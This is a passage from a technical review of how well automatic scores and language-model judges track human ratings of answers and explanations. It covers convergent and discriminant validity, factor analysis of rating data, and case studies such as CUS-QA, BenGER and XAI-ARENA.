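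2. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern, whichever methods are used.

The last three concern discriminant validity, meaning that a measure does not correlate too highly with measures of something else. A researcher who reports only that a new score correlates with the intended rating has checked convergent validity but not discriminant validity.

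For the leaderboard, the two traits can be answer quality and explanation quality, and the two methods are automatic scoring and human rating. The table gives Kendall's τ between the systems' averages.

| Pair | In common | Ten real systems | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-F1 and correctness | Trait (answers) | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Supporting-fact F1 and utility | Trait (explanations) | 0.03 | 0.26 |
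| Answer-F1 and supporting-fact F1 | Method (automatic) | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Correctness and utility | Method (rating) | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Answer-F1 and utility | Neither | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Supporting-fact F1 and correctness | Neither | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Supporting-fact F1 fails the test because it correlates more strongly with the correctness of answers than with the utility of explanations, with or without the synthetic systems. It also fails when consistency is used instead of utility, because answer-F1 predicts consistency as well as supporting-fact F1 does among the real systems.

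Answer-F1 does better but does not fully pass. Among the ten real systems, it correlates more strongly with correctness (0.58) than supporting-fact F1 does (0.49), but with so few systems this gap could easily be chance, and the order reverses across all fifteen. The two automatic scores also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with its corresponding human rating.

A correlation of 0.82 between two automatic scores is what a method effect would produce, but it could also arise because the traits themselves are related. Teams that build better language models into their systems probably improve both the answers and the choice of sentences. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because although correctness and utility correlate at only 0.38 among the real systems, five of the ten have the same average utility, which leaves little variation to correlate. Campbell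 and Fiske acknowledge this difficulty in separating the explanations and recommend using methods that are as different as possible. The requirement about patterns can't help either, because two traits have only one relation between them.

Campbell and Fiske also discuss a personality questionnaire in which the same answers counted towards several scales. They note that this must have inflated the correlations between the scales, and their remedy was to write more questions and count each one only once. Joint-F1 reuses the answer and supporting-fact scores, so its correlations with them are inflated in the same way.

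*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to three experts' ratings of summaries from 17 systems, treating each expert as a separate method. Different experts' ratings of coherence correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, but a single expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated almost as highly, at 0.65 to 0.71. The experts may therefore have rated much the same thing in both cases. If so, a developer who tuned a score to match their coherence ratings could not be sure that it measured coherence. The three experts also followed the same instructions, which makes them rather similar methods, so a comparison with a different kind of evidence would be a harder test.

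Xiao and colleagues found that a language-model-based score designed for coherence correlated more strongly with experts' ratings of fluency and relevance than with their ratings of coherence.

### Thirty ratings, four factors

People may distinguish fewer qualities than a questionnaire asks about. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study run by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. In a pilot, 514 people in the United States completed six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or a trip, with a different language model for each. They then rated the models on 30 qualities, including accuracy, tone, flexibility and honesty.

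The data passed the preliminary checks easily, with a KMO of 0.931. Petrova and colleagues tried three, four and five factors with a promax rotation. The three- and five-factor versions produced communalities above 1, known as Heywood cases. A communality is the share of a measure's variance that the factors explain, so it cannot exceed 1. Heywood cases usually mean that the model has the wrong number of factors or that some measures are nearly duplicates.

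They also tried confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers assign measures to factors beforehand and check how well the data fit. They expected task effectiveness, communication, reasoning, adaptiveness and trust to be separate factors. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006, again an impossible value, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. The ratings therefore gave no way to separate how well a model reasoned from how well it completed the task.

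Petrova and colleagues sorted the ratings into four groups: task performance and reasoning, fluidity and adaptiveness, communication style, and trust and safety. To support this grouping, they report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how reliable the total of several ratings is. It ranged from 0.893 to 0.969. For the eight ratings of task performance and reasoning, an alpha of 0.969 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.80 between pairs. These values show that the ratings within each group vary together, but they are not evidence that the groups differ. If all 30 ratings measured general satisfaction, alpha would also be high for four arbitrary groups.

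The main study gives some reason to keep the groups apart anyway. More than 23,000 people compared pairs of models, and Grok 3 ranked second of 28 for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style and for fluidity. Two qualities can be highly correlated across most models and still differ for a particular one. The comparisons also showed that some qualities are hard to judge from a conversation. People declared a tie in 65% of the comparisons for trust and safety, compared with 10% for the overall winner.

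Similarly, in the leaderboard ratings, utility and consistency clearly differed only for the system that paired random answers with annotated sentences. A factor analysis summarises how measures usually vary, so it can group two measures under one factor even if the distinction between them matters for one system. Anyone who relied on the loading table to justify using a single rating of explanations would be unable to recognise such a system.

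Automatic scores may not reflect the factors found in human ratings. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) builds on earlier work that predicted people's overall judgments from their ratings of separate qualities. Replacing those ratings with automatic scores did not work. The correlations were generally small and varied between datasets, and adding more scores to a prediction often made it worse.

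### A better design

Using fewer scores would avoid most of the problems with the leaderboard analysis. One answer-level score, one or two supporting-fact scores, LocA and one measure of length would contain nearly all the information in the fifteen scores that Schuff and colleagues used. The analysis should exclude the joint scores, because a researcher can calculate their correlations afterwards. With only one answer-level score, an answer factor could appear only if that score varied together with human ratings, which is what the analysis is meant to test.

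A factor needs about three measures to be well defined, so the study would need more ratings to replace the discarded scores. Instead of rating one statement about utility, participants could rate three, for example whether the explanation contains the evidence they need, whether it would expose a wrong answer and whether they would want anything more before deciding. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) shows that this can work. People rated German texts on scales between pairs of opposite adjectives. After removing the less useful pairs, the researchers were left with eight, which formed four factors in each of the two types of text they studied.

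One group of people should rate the answers and another the explanations. A participant's general mood could then no longer make ratings of correctness and utility correlate, so any remaining correlation would have to come from the outputs. Campbell and Fiske found stronger method effects when the same observers rated two traits together than when the measures came from separate tasks.

Most of the systems should be real, and the researchers need more systems than measures. If they can't find enough, they can treat each output as a row in the analysis. Twenty systems answering 50 questions would give 1,000 rows, but several people would need to rate each output. Subtracting each question's average from its scores and ratings would keep differences in difficulty from creating a separate factor. Outputs from the same system would still resemble one another, so confidence intervals for the loadings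 should come from resampling whole systems. Synthetic systems would remain useful for checking whether people notice a particular fault, and the researchers could report the analysis with and without them.

An oblique rotation is safer than varimax because it shows how strongly the factors are correlated. If they are unrelated, the correlations will be near zero and the loadings will be much like those from varimax. Xiao and colleagues also recommend a version of factor analysis for ordered categories when the data are ratings on a short scale, because the ordinary model treats the steps between ratings as equal. With any of these methods, the report should include every loading, the communalities and the correlations between factors. For 20 measures and four factors, there are 80 loadings, which fit on a page.

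Factors found in one set of data may be accidents of that set, so the last step is to look for them in another. Contreras derived the factors from half of the questionnaire runs and compared them with the other half, using Tucker's congruence:

φ = Σ(λ × λ′) / √(Σλ² × Σλ′²)

Here λ and λ′ are a measure's loadings on the same factor in the two halves, and the sums run over all the measures. A value of 1 means that the pattern of loadings is identical, and Contreras treats factors with a value of 0.95 or more as equivalent. All five factors reached at least 0.957. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so Contreras also left out each developer's models in turn. Most factors still matched, but the verbosity factor's congruence fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. For question answering, leaving out one system or one research team at a time would show whether a factor depends on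 a few unusual systems, as the leaderboard factors probably do.

With new systems, researchers can move on to confirmatory analysis and compare two models, one in which supporting-fact F1 loads on the same factor as the utility ratings and one in which it loads only on the answer factor. If the second model fits just as well, supporting-fact F1 has not been shown to measure anything about explanations that answer scores miss. Good overall fit is not enough by itself. Xiao and colleagues' four-factor model fitted the experts' ratings almost perfectly, even though coherence and relevance were barely distinguishable. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* first fits a model with several measures for each trait and method, then applies Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to the correlations between the resulting factors. This removes much of the random error from the comparisons.

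Even a factor that replicates may not measure what its name suggests. Each factor in Contreras's questionnaire was reliable (alpha of at least 0.930), but the models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of how they behaved.

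## Testing scores for free-form answers

HotpotQA's answers are names, dates and other short pieces of text copied from the source, which makes them easy to grade by token overlap. On that dataset, answer-F1 followed people's correctness ratings fairly well and loaded on the same factor. But most systems now write sentences or paragraphs, and there are many ways to word a correct answer. Overlap scores still track judged correctness in some tests of these longer answers, but in others they barely do. Developers increasingly use a language-model judge instead, a language model prompted to grade the answer.

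### How overlap goes wrong

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives an example in which the reference answer is "8 September 2010" and the system writes "Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010." The answer is correct, but its exact match score is 0. Its token F1 is 0.50, because six of its nine tokens are not in the reference. The table adds two wrong answers and shows what the scores would be if the full sentence were the reference.

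| Answer | Right? | F1 with the date as reference | F1 with the sentence as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2010 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 September 2011 | No | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2011 | No | 0.33 | 0.89 |

With either reference, a wrong answer scores higher than a right one. The sentence with the wrong year gets 0.89 because token F1 gives the year no more weight than the word "was".

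Abbreviations cause similar scoring errors. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) mentions a question whose reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". The answer "the FBI" shares no tokens with it and scores 0, while "Federal Bureau of Prisons", a different agency, would score 0.75. Annotators can list several answers, but they are unlikely to think of every acceptable answer.

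Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) tested BERTScore in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*. BERTScore represents each word as a vector that depends on its context and gives credit for words with similar vectors. It did not correlate more strongly with human judgments than existing scores did. The same group later collected 40,000 human ratings of generated answers from six datasets and trained a new automatic score on them (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020). For *Tomayto, Tomahto* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022), people compared answers with references while looking at the question and the source passage. The question matters because "2010" is a complete answer when someone asks for the year but not when they ask for the date.

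Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) graded the answers of several systems by hand in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They found that exact match severely underestimated accuracy, mostly because correct answers differed in form from the reference answers. A prompted language model was a reasonable substitute for human graders, although it could not detect unsupported material in long answers. The study covered short factual questions, and Kamalloo and colleagues called for similar work on multi-step questions like those in HotpotQA.

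### CUS-QA

*CUS-QA* has questions about facts that are well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but not abroad, such as which city the Tatra factory is in. Native speakers wrote each question and its answer in their own language and in English. Five language models answered the text questions, with instructions to keep their answers short. Two annotators compared each answer with the reference and marked it correct or incorrect. They agreed well, with κ between 0.78 and 0.91 depending on the country and language.

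The table shows how several automatic scores correlated with these marks. chrF counts shared sequences of characters instead of whole words, BLEURT is a model trained to imitate human ratings, and M-Prometheus is a language model trained specifically as a judge.

| Score | Systems, Pearson | Systems, Spearman | Single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.88 | 0.73 | not reported |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
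| chrF | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore | 0.86 | 0.82 | not reported |
| BLEURT | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| M-Prometheus as judge | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The system-level figures are averages over six combinations of country and language, each with only five systems. Swapping two neighbouring systems in the ranking lowers a Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the differences between the overlap scores mean little.

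The Ukrainian results also seem to contain an error. The detailed table gives identical automatic scores for Ukraine and Czechia, and the published Ukrainian correlation for the Llama judge in English (0.70) matches the one calculated from these copied scores. Another table in the paper gives what appear to be the judge's real scores for Ukraine. With those, the Llama judge ranks the five systems exactly as people did in all six combinations. Leaving Ukraine out hardly changes the average Spearman correlations of the overlap scores.

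ROUGE-L's average correlation for single answers may also be too low. The correlation was only 0.15 for answers in Ukrainian, compared with 0.43 to 0.66 elsewhere. Perhaps the program discarded Cyrillic letters, as one widely used version of ROUGE does. Without the Ukrainian answers, the average would be 0.54, still well below the judges' correlations.

The overlap scores probably tracked human ratings so well at the system level because the reference answers are mostly short noun phrases, averaging about 20 characters in Czech and Slovak. Many are names, which are hard to paraphrase. In this respect, CUS-QA is closer to HotpotQA than to a test with paragraph-length answers. On questions about photographs, which the models usually got wrong, BLEU's system-level Pearson correlation fell to 0.58, while the Llama judge's was 0.99.

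### Why a score can rank systems well and grade answers badly

Suppose a score averages 0.6 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. A randomly chosen wrong answer will then score higher than a randomly chosen right one about 24% of the time. The correlation between score and correctness over single answers is about 0.45, roughly what ROUGE-L achieved.

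Suppose one system gets 60% of its answers right and another 45%. Their average scores should be about 0.48 and 0.435. Over 500 questions, chance would typically move the gap by only about 0.02, so the score would favour the better system about 98% of the time. The score is still wrong about single answers as often as before, but most of these errors cancel out in the average.

The Llama judge's mistakes cancelled out in much the same way. Out of every 100 answers to text questions, people accepted about 33. The judge rejected 4 of those and accepted 5 that people had rejected, so its total was 34. It also tended to misjudge the same questions for several models, including some about the singer Karel Gott and the football club Baník Ostrava. Such errors raise or lower all the models' scores together, so they have little effect on the ranking.

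Some of the overlap scores' errors favoured one system over another. On the Czech questions, people judged 35.5% of EuroLLM's answers correct and 28.7% of Llama 3.1's, but BLEU, chrF and ROUGE-L all ranked Llama 3.1 higher. EuroLLM's correct answers more often included irrelevant material, which lowers overlap without making an answer wrong. Across the text questions, the overlap scores correlated slightly better with human marks when an answer also had to be true and relevant to count as good, so they were measuring conciseness as well as correctness.

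The judge was biased toward English answers, wrongly accepting 7 to 9 of every 100, but only 2 or 3 of every 100 in the local languages. On questions about Czechia, Llama 3.3 did 6 percentage points better in Czech than in English when people rated its answers, but only 1 point better when the judge, which was the same model, rated them. Even so, the judge ranked the five systems perfectly within each language.

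### Statistics problems and German law

Two studies from 2026 tested automatic scores on longer answers and got very different results. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026) gave 50 statistics questions to five language models. Human graders marked each solution from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning. Three of the models then graded the solutions using the same marking scheme and a reference solution.

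Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, used 45 solutions to 15 German law cases. Each case had one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person who could use AI and one by a language model alone. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing who or what had written it. The main judge was GPT-5.4-mini.

The table gives correlations with correctness marks for statistics and with overall grades for law. Nagarkar and colleagues report Kendall's τ, so the second column gives an approximate Pearson correlation, converted as for the leaderboard results. METEOR is an overlap score that also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches. Sentence-embedding scores turn each text into one vector and compare the vectors.

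| Score | Statistics, τ | Statistics, approximate Pearson | German law, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | not tested | not tested | 0.68 |
| METEOR | not tested | not tested | 0.72 |
| BERTScore | 0.05 | 0.07 | not reported |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Language-model judges | 0.28 to 0.47 | 0.42 to 0.68 | 0.76 |

On statistics, all the overlap and embedding scores did much worse than even the worst judge. The judges may be better than they appear in the table, because Nagarkar and colleagues broke ties between marks by adding random noise, which pulls τ towards zero.

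On law, the judge had the highest correlation, but 45 solutions are too few to show that it was better than METEOR. The Fisher transformation gives approximate 95% confidence intervals of 0.60 to 0.86 for the judge and 0.54 to 0.84 for METEOR.

Part of the explanation is that right answers look different in each subject. A German law student has to name the relevant rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and state the result. Good solutions to the same case therefore cite the same statutes and use many of the same phrases. Only 20 of the 100 marks are for the correct result, and most of the others are for steps that can be recognised from the words used.

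In statistics, a wrong solution can use all the right terms. For example, a gambler who starts with $50 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin has a 0.25 probability of reaching $200 before going broke. One solution refers to Markov chains, states and transitions, as the reference does, but misapplies them and gets about 0.05. A correct solution to another question ends with 3/8 where the reference has 0.375, so the two final answers share no tokens.

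The judges also had trouble with wrong solutions. The DeepSeek judge gave the gambler solution 3.5 out of 5 for correctness and called it "mostly correct", but gave the flawless solution ending in 3/8 only 4.5. Nagarkar and colleagues found that the judges were generally better at grading the output of stronger models, and tended to score wrong answers too high.

Sentence embeddings did badly in both studies, probably because any two solutions to the same problem are about the same topic. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with 11,528 open-ended questions from Reddit. Embeddings easily distinguished a model's answer to one question from its answer to another, but gave five models almost identical scores. BERTScore precision seemed to separate the models better, but this advantage disappeared after controlling for answer length. *RECOM* had no human ratings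 of correctness, so it doesn't show which model was best.

### The effect of a shared reference

The high correlations on law may also arise because the automatic scores and the human ratings depend on the same reference solution. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR compare each solution with one written by an expert, and Nagl and colleagues point out that the reviewers' grading scheme was based on that same expert solution. The scores should therefore correlate to some extent with any competent grader's ratings.

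If the reference is right and complete, both the reviewers and the score should reward solutions that resemble it. But both may penalize good solutions that take a different route. For example, a student's defense of a respectable minority view of a statute will have low overlap with the reference, and a reviewer with the reference at hand may also mark it down. If so, this shared error will raise the correlation between the score and the human ratings.

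But a shared reference cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies. The statistics graders also judged correctness by consistency with known results, and BLEU still failed to track their ratings. Sharing a reference with the graders seems to help an overlap score only when they reward things that appear in the reference's wording. A number at the end of a page of working adds almost nothing to BLEU, even if the graders give it a lot of weight.

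Solution length may also matter, since a longer solution can cover more of the issues and contain more of the reference's words. When Nagl and colleagues controlled for length, the correlations for the overlap scores weakened but did not disappear.

Nagl and colleagues also checked whether the judge rewarded solutions for resembling the reference. The judge's grade minus the reviewers' average correlated negatively with overlap (−0.54 for BLEU), so compared with people, the judge gave too little credit to solutions close to the reference. The researchers take this as evidence against such a bias. But a judge that used a narrower range of marks would produce the same pattern, because it would give lower marks than people to the best solutions, which also had high overlap.

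A better test would have a second group of experts grade the same solutions without the reference, or with one by a different writer. If BLEU's correlation fell sharply, much of the original agreement would have come from the particular reference used. There is some evidence that the choice of reference matters. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study of news summaries in which new references by freelance writers improved ROUGE-L's correlation with ratings of faithfulness to the article.

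The HotpotQA raters never saw the annotated answers, so a shared reference could not have raised the correlation between answer-F1 and their ratings. However, the raters often had to guess. Graders who know the subject and can consult the sources, but do not see the reference the score uses, would avoid both problems.

### Judges of correctness in 2026

Several other studies from 2026 compared language-model judges with people, and many of the results show close agreement. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents, a judge matched human labels on 92.7% of 300 answers. In *ListQA* (2026), where the answers are lists, the judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list items (κ = 0.79), and the F1 scores calculated from its decisions correlated at 0.965 with those calculated from people's. Dividing a long answer into items makes each of the judge's decisions simpler.

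*Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) reports even higher agreement for questions about videos. The judge and the annotators agreed on 95.8% of decisions, while two annotators agreed with each other on 93.7%. However, the annotators saw the judge's decision first and only had to say whether it was right. People tend to go along with a plausible suggestion, so this procedure probably overstates the agreement. Having annotators label the answers before they see the judge's decision would avoid this problem.

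High agreement can also hide a bias. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.74. But the judge was stricter than people in nearly all of the disagreements. People accepted but the judge rejected 10.8% of all answers, often for being true but not specific enough. The reverse happened with only 0.9%. The judge therefore put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, while people put it at 72.0%.

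In other studies the judges were too lenient. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 gave its answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, compared with 1.24 from people, and κ was only 0.14. κ was much higher (0.40) for whether the answers kept to the retrieved documents, which the judge could check against the text it was given. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports worse results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model. Its average marks on two criteria were 0.57 and 0.51, while a human annotator's average was 0.05 on both. The model and the annotator gave identical marks about 60% of the time, presumably because so many answers got zero from both, but κ was only about 0.1.

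Judges may also be less reliable on answers written by other models, which are the ones developers most need to grade. In the German law study, the judge's marks for whether the result was correct correlated with people's at 0.76 on solutions by humans, but at 0.62 on solutions by language models. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether a judge could replace a human reviewer, by counting how many of the five reviewers it matched or beat. GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat three on the human solutions and none on the models' solutions. All six judges they tried did worse on the models' solutions, although there were only 15 of these.

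If people label a sample of the answers, developers can correct a judge's estimate of accuracy:

corrected accuracy = (share the judge accepts − a) / (b − a)

Here a is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and b is the share of right answers it accepts. In *Beyond Case Law*, a is about 0.03 and b is 0.85. If the judge accepted 50% of another system's answers, the corrected accuracy would be (0.50 − 0.03) / (0.85 − 0.03), or about 57%. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for both systems. The Llama judge's error rates in *CUS-QA* changed with the language of the answer, so it is safer to label some answers from every system in every language.

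## Testing scores for written explanations

Written explanations are harder to score than answers. Graders who know a subject can usually agree on whether an answer is right, but the same answer can have several good explanations. Developers have scored explanations by comparing them with a reference, measuring their technical properties and, increasingly, having a language model rate them.

### Comparing an explanation with a reference

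Early results for reference-based scores were poor. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) tested such scores on three datasets in which a system answers a question about an image, or decides whether a statement fits the image, and explains its answer. The best score had a Spearman correlation of 0.29 with human ratings. *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu et al., 2021) found a best correlation of 0.39, although two different human ratings of the explanations had a correlation of 0.82. The ratings were therefore not just noise, though raters' general impressions of an explanation may have raised or lowered both.

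*On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen et al., 2021) compared automatic scores with expert judgments of explanations for science questions. The scores understated the experts' judgments by up to 36%, probably because a dataset usually contains only one of the possible good explanations.

Suppose the reference explanation for the Ghanzi question is "Ghanzi lies in the Kalahari, which covers 900,000 km²." Token F1, calculated as for HotpotQA answers, gives these scores to two alternatives:

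| Explanation | Good? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The desert around the town is the Kalahari. Its area is 900,000 km². | Yes | 0.33 |
| Ghanzi lies in the Sahara, which covers 900,000 km². | No | 0.88 |

More references would raise the score of the good explanation but would not lower the score of the bad one, which differs from the original reference only in the most important word.

As with answers, such errors distort a ranking only if they affect some systems more than others. Here, a system that happens to write like the annotators will lose fewer points than one that explains equally well but writes differently.

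### Measuring technical properties

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tested seven reference-free scores on counterfactual explanations. The scores measured properties such as how many features of a case the explanation changed, by how much, and how closely the changed case resembled the training data. 167 people rated 85 explanations of decisions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, with about 24 people rating each explanation.

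Over all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with people's combined rating (r = 0.31). This score measures whether the changed case is closer to training examples of its new class than to those of other classes. The other six scores had correlations below 0.1 in size. Some correlations were much larger within single datasets, but their signs differed between datasets. Several scores had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with ratings of the mushroom explanations, while the significant correlations for obesity were between 0.37 and 0.52, and none were significant for heart disease.

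The researchers conclude that people preferred smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity, but this may be backwards. Participants chose from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a low number was a good rating. The published averages seem to use the same scale, because if high numbers were good, understandability would be the worst-rated quality. If the correlations use it too, people preferred larger changes for mushrooms. That would also explain why explanations with more changes had lower numbers for "sufficient detail", which would be odd if low numbers were bad. Either way, no score worked across all three datasets.

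The researchers also trained five kinds of model to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of scores, then tested them on explanations not used in training. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for worse ones. Linear regression averaged −1.25, and the best kind of model, a random forest, averaged −0.47. The random forest reached 0.33 when predicting satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, but this was the best of 127 combinations, so luck probably contributed.

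However, the study was a fairly weak test of combined scores. Each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, with 20 to 24 used for training, so a regression with seven scores can easily fit noise. All the explanations also came from one method, and their average ratings differed little, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the four-point scale. The results are a good reason not to use these scores in place of human ratings, but they do not rule out that some combination could work.

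### A judge for explanations of tabular models

A language-model judge can rate an explanation on any quality that a developer describes. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of models that use tables of data to predict outcomes, such as whether a customer will leave a telephone company. It rated eight qualities, including clarity, actionability (whether the explanation helps the user take the right next step), transparency and faithfulness. These qualities would also suit question-answering systems, which the study did not test. GPT-5.4's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.693 with human ratings.

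Forty-eight people recruited through Prolific each rated six explanations of a single customer's case. The comparison used the four explanations without charts, which were two lists of features with their contributions to the prediction and two counterfactuals. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged the ratings of each explanation on each of eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of human and judge averages. The correlation of 0.693 is over these 32 pairs.

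A correlation calculated this way can be high even if the judge cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one. In the full study, the judge gave an average of 5.7 out of 7 for clarity and 3.0 for transparency. If people also rate explanations higher for clarity than for transparency, a judge that gave those two marks to every explanation without reading it would get a positive correlation. The useless translation score, which reflected only how hard each sentence was to translate, got a positive correlation in the same way.

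A developer choosing between explanations needs to know whether people and the judge rank them alike on a given quality. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 1.00 (perfect agreement) for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 (near-complete reversal) for actionability. Each correlation covers only four explanations, and two random rankings of four items match exactly one time in 24, so even the perfect correlations are weak evidence. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call the results for individual qualities exploratory, but the headline figure is based on the same four explanations.

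The judge rated each explanation from the points of view of a developer, a data scientist, a manager and a user without technical knowledge. The role made a large difference to the ratings, especially those for simplicity. But the main comparison averaged over all four roles and all the participants, so it does not show whether the judge, in the role of a manager, rates explanations as managers do.

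The judge's faithfulness ratings may reflect the reputation of each explanation method, because the prompt named the method and the method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the ratings. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also calculated a deletion score, which resembles the first half of FARM. It removes the features that the explanation presents as most important and measures how much the prediction changes. Its correlation with the judge's faithfulness ratings was −0.13. Scores for stability, meaning whether similar cases get similar explanations, correlated with the ratings at 0.66 to 0.75, but much of this correlation could have come from one method being both more stable and rated as more faithful than the other. Hiding or swapping the methods' names would show how much the ratings depended on the names.

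### Judges of quantized models' explanations

Judges did worse in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), which examined quantization. This technique stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Twelve versions of the language model Qwen2.5 (three sizes, each at full precision and with three kinds of quantization) classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and generated an explanation for each answer.

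The 48 human raters, all native English speakers, scored the explanations for trustworthiness and coherence on a five-point scale. They agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's α, an agreement measure similar to κ, was 0.71). Three language models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B, judged the same explanations. None of the correlations between the models' average scores and the human averages was significant. The highest were 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 on trustworthiness and 0.50 for GPT-OSS-120B on coherence.

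With only twelve versions, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to 0.84, so the lack of significance does not show that the judges failed. A more serious weakness is that the correlations may depend on one version. In the published averages, people and both judges gave the 32-billion-parameter model with AWQ, a kind of quantization, the lowest ratings for both qualities. The table shows the Pearson correlations recalculated with and without this version. It also includes BARTScore, which automatically compares an explanation with a human-written one.

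| Score | Human rating | All 12 versions | Without the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Trustworthiness | 0.51 | −0.25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Coherence | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| BARTScore | Coherence | 0.51 | 0.05 |

The judges identified one unusually poor version but showed little ability to rank the others, much as joint-F1 did with DecompRC. BARTScore did as well as the best judge, even though its averages covered the whole dataset rather than the few explanations that people read.

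The human averages were not very precise either. Each came from about 30 ratings, if the work was evenly divided. If single ratings vary by about one point, chance would typically move an average by about 0.2, while the standard deviation of the twelve trustworthiness averages was only 0.29. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the effects of quantization were subtle and that the judges relied on surface features such as fluency and length. DeepSeek-R1 gave all but one version more than 4.7 out of 5 for trustworthiness, which left little room to distinguish them, while people's averages ranged from 2.55 to 3.51.

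Agreement between judges was a poor predictor of agreement with people. For trustworthiness, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B correlated with each other at 0.86, and at 0.95 without the worst version. Gemma3-27B correlated with neither. A developer who tested only the first two would have missed this disagreement, and their correlation could reflect a shared error about trustworthiness as easily as a real property of the explanations.

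The judges disagreed much more about counterfactual examples, in which Qwen2.5 edited the first sentence so that its decision would change. Scores from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B were essentially uncorrelated on both qualities. GPT-OSS-120B gave eleven of the twelve versions less than 2 out of 5 for trustworthiness, while people gave every version at least 2.69. It is not obvious what it means to trust a sentence about an invented situation, so some of the disagreement may come from raters and judges interpreting the question differently.

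### Does a judge measure the quality it names?

Language-model judges usually justify their marks in fluent prose, which makes the marks look reasonable even when they are wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) calls this high face validity. It argues that researchers have paid too little attention to construct validity, which is whether a judge measures the quality it is supposed to measure rather than something correlated with it. Convergent and discriminant correlations are one way to test construct validity.

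*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides data for such a test. Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged every interpretation, and three people rated each one in a sample of 60, twelve from each model. The table gives Spearman correlations between the judge's average ratings and people's. "Faithfulness" here means keeping to what the speaker said.

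| Human rating | Judge's coherence score | Judge's faithfulness score | Judge's correctness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Preservation of nuance | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coherence | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The judge's coherence score tracked human ratings of accuracy better than human ratings of coherence, while its correctness score tracked human ratings of coherence best, so the two labels appear to be swapped. But every correlation in the table is based on only five models, and the correlations of 0.63 and 0.36 are not significant.

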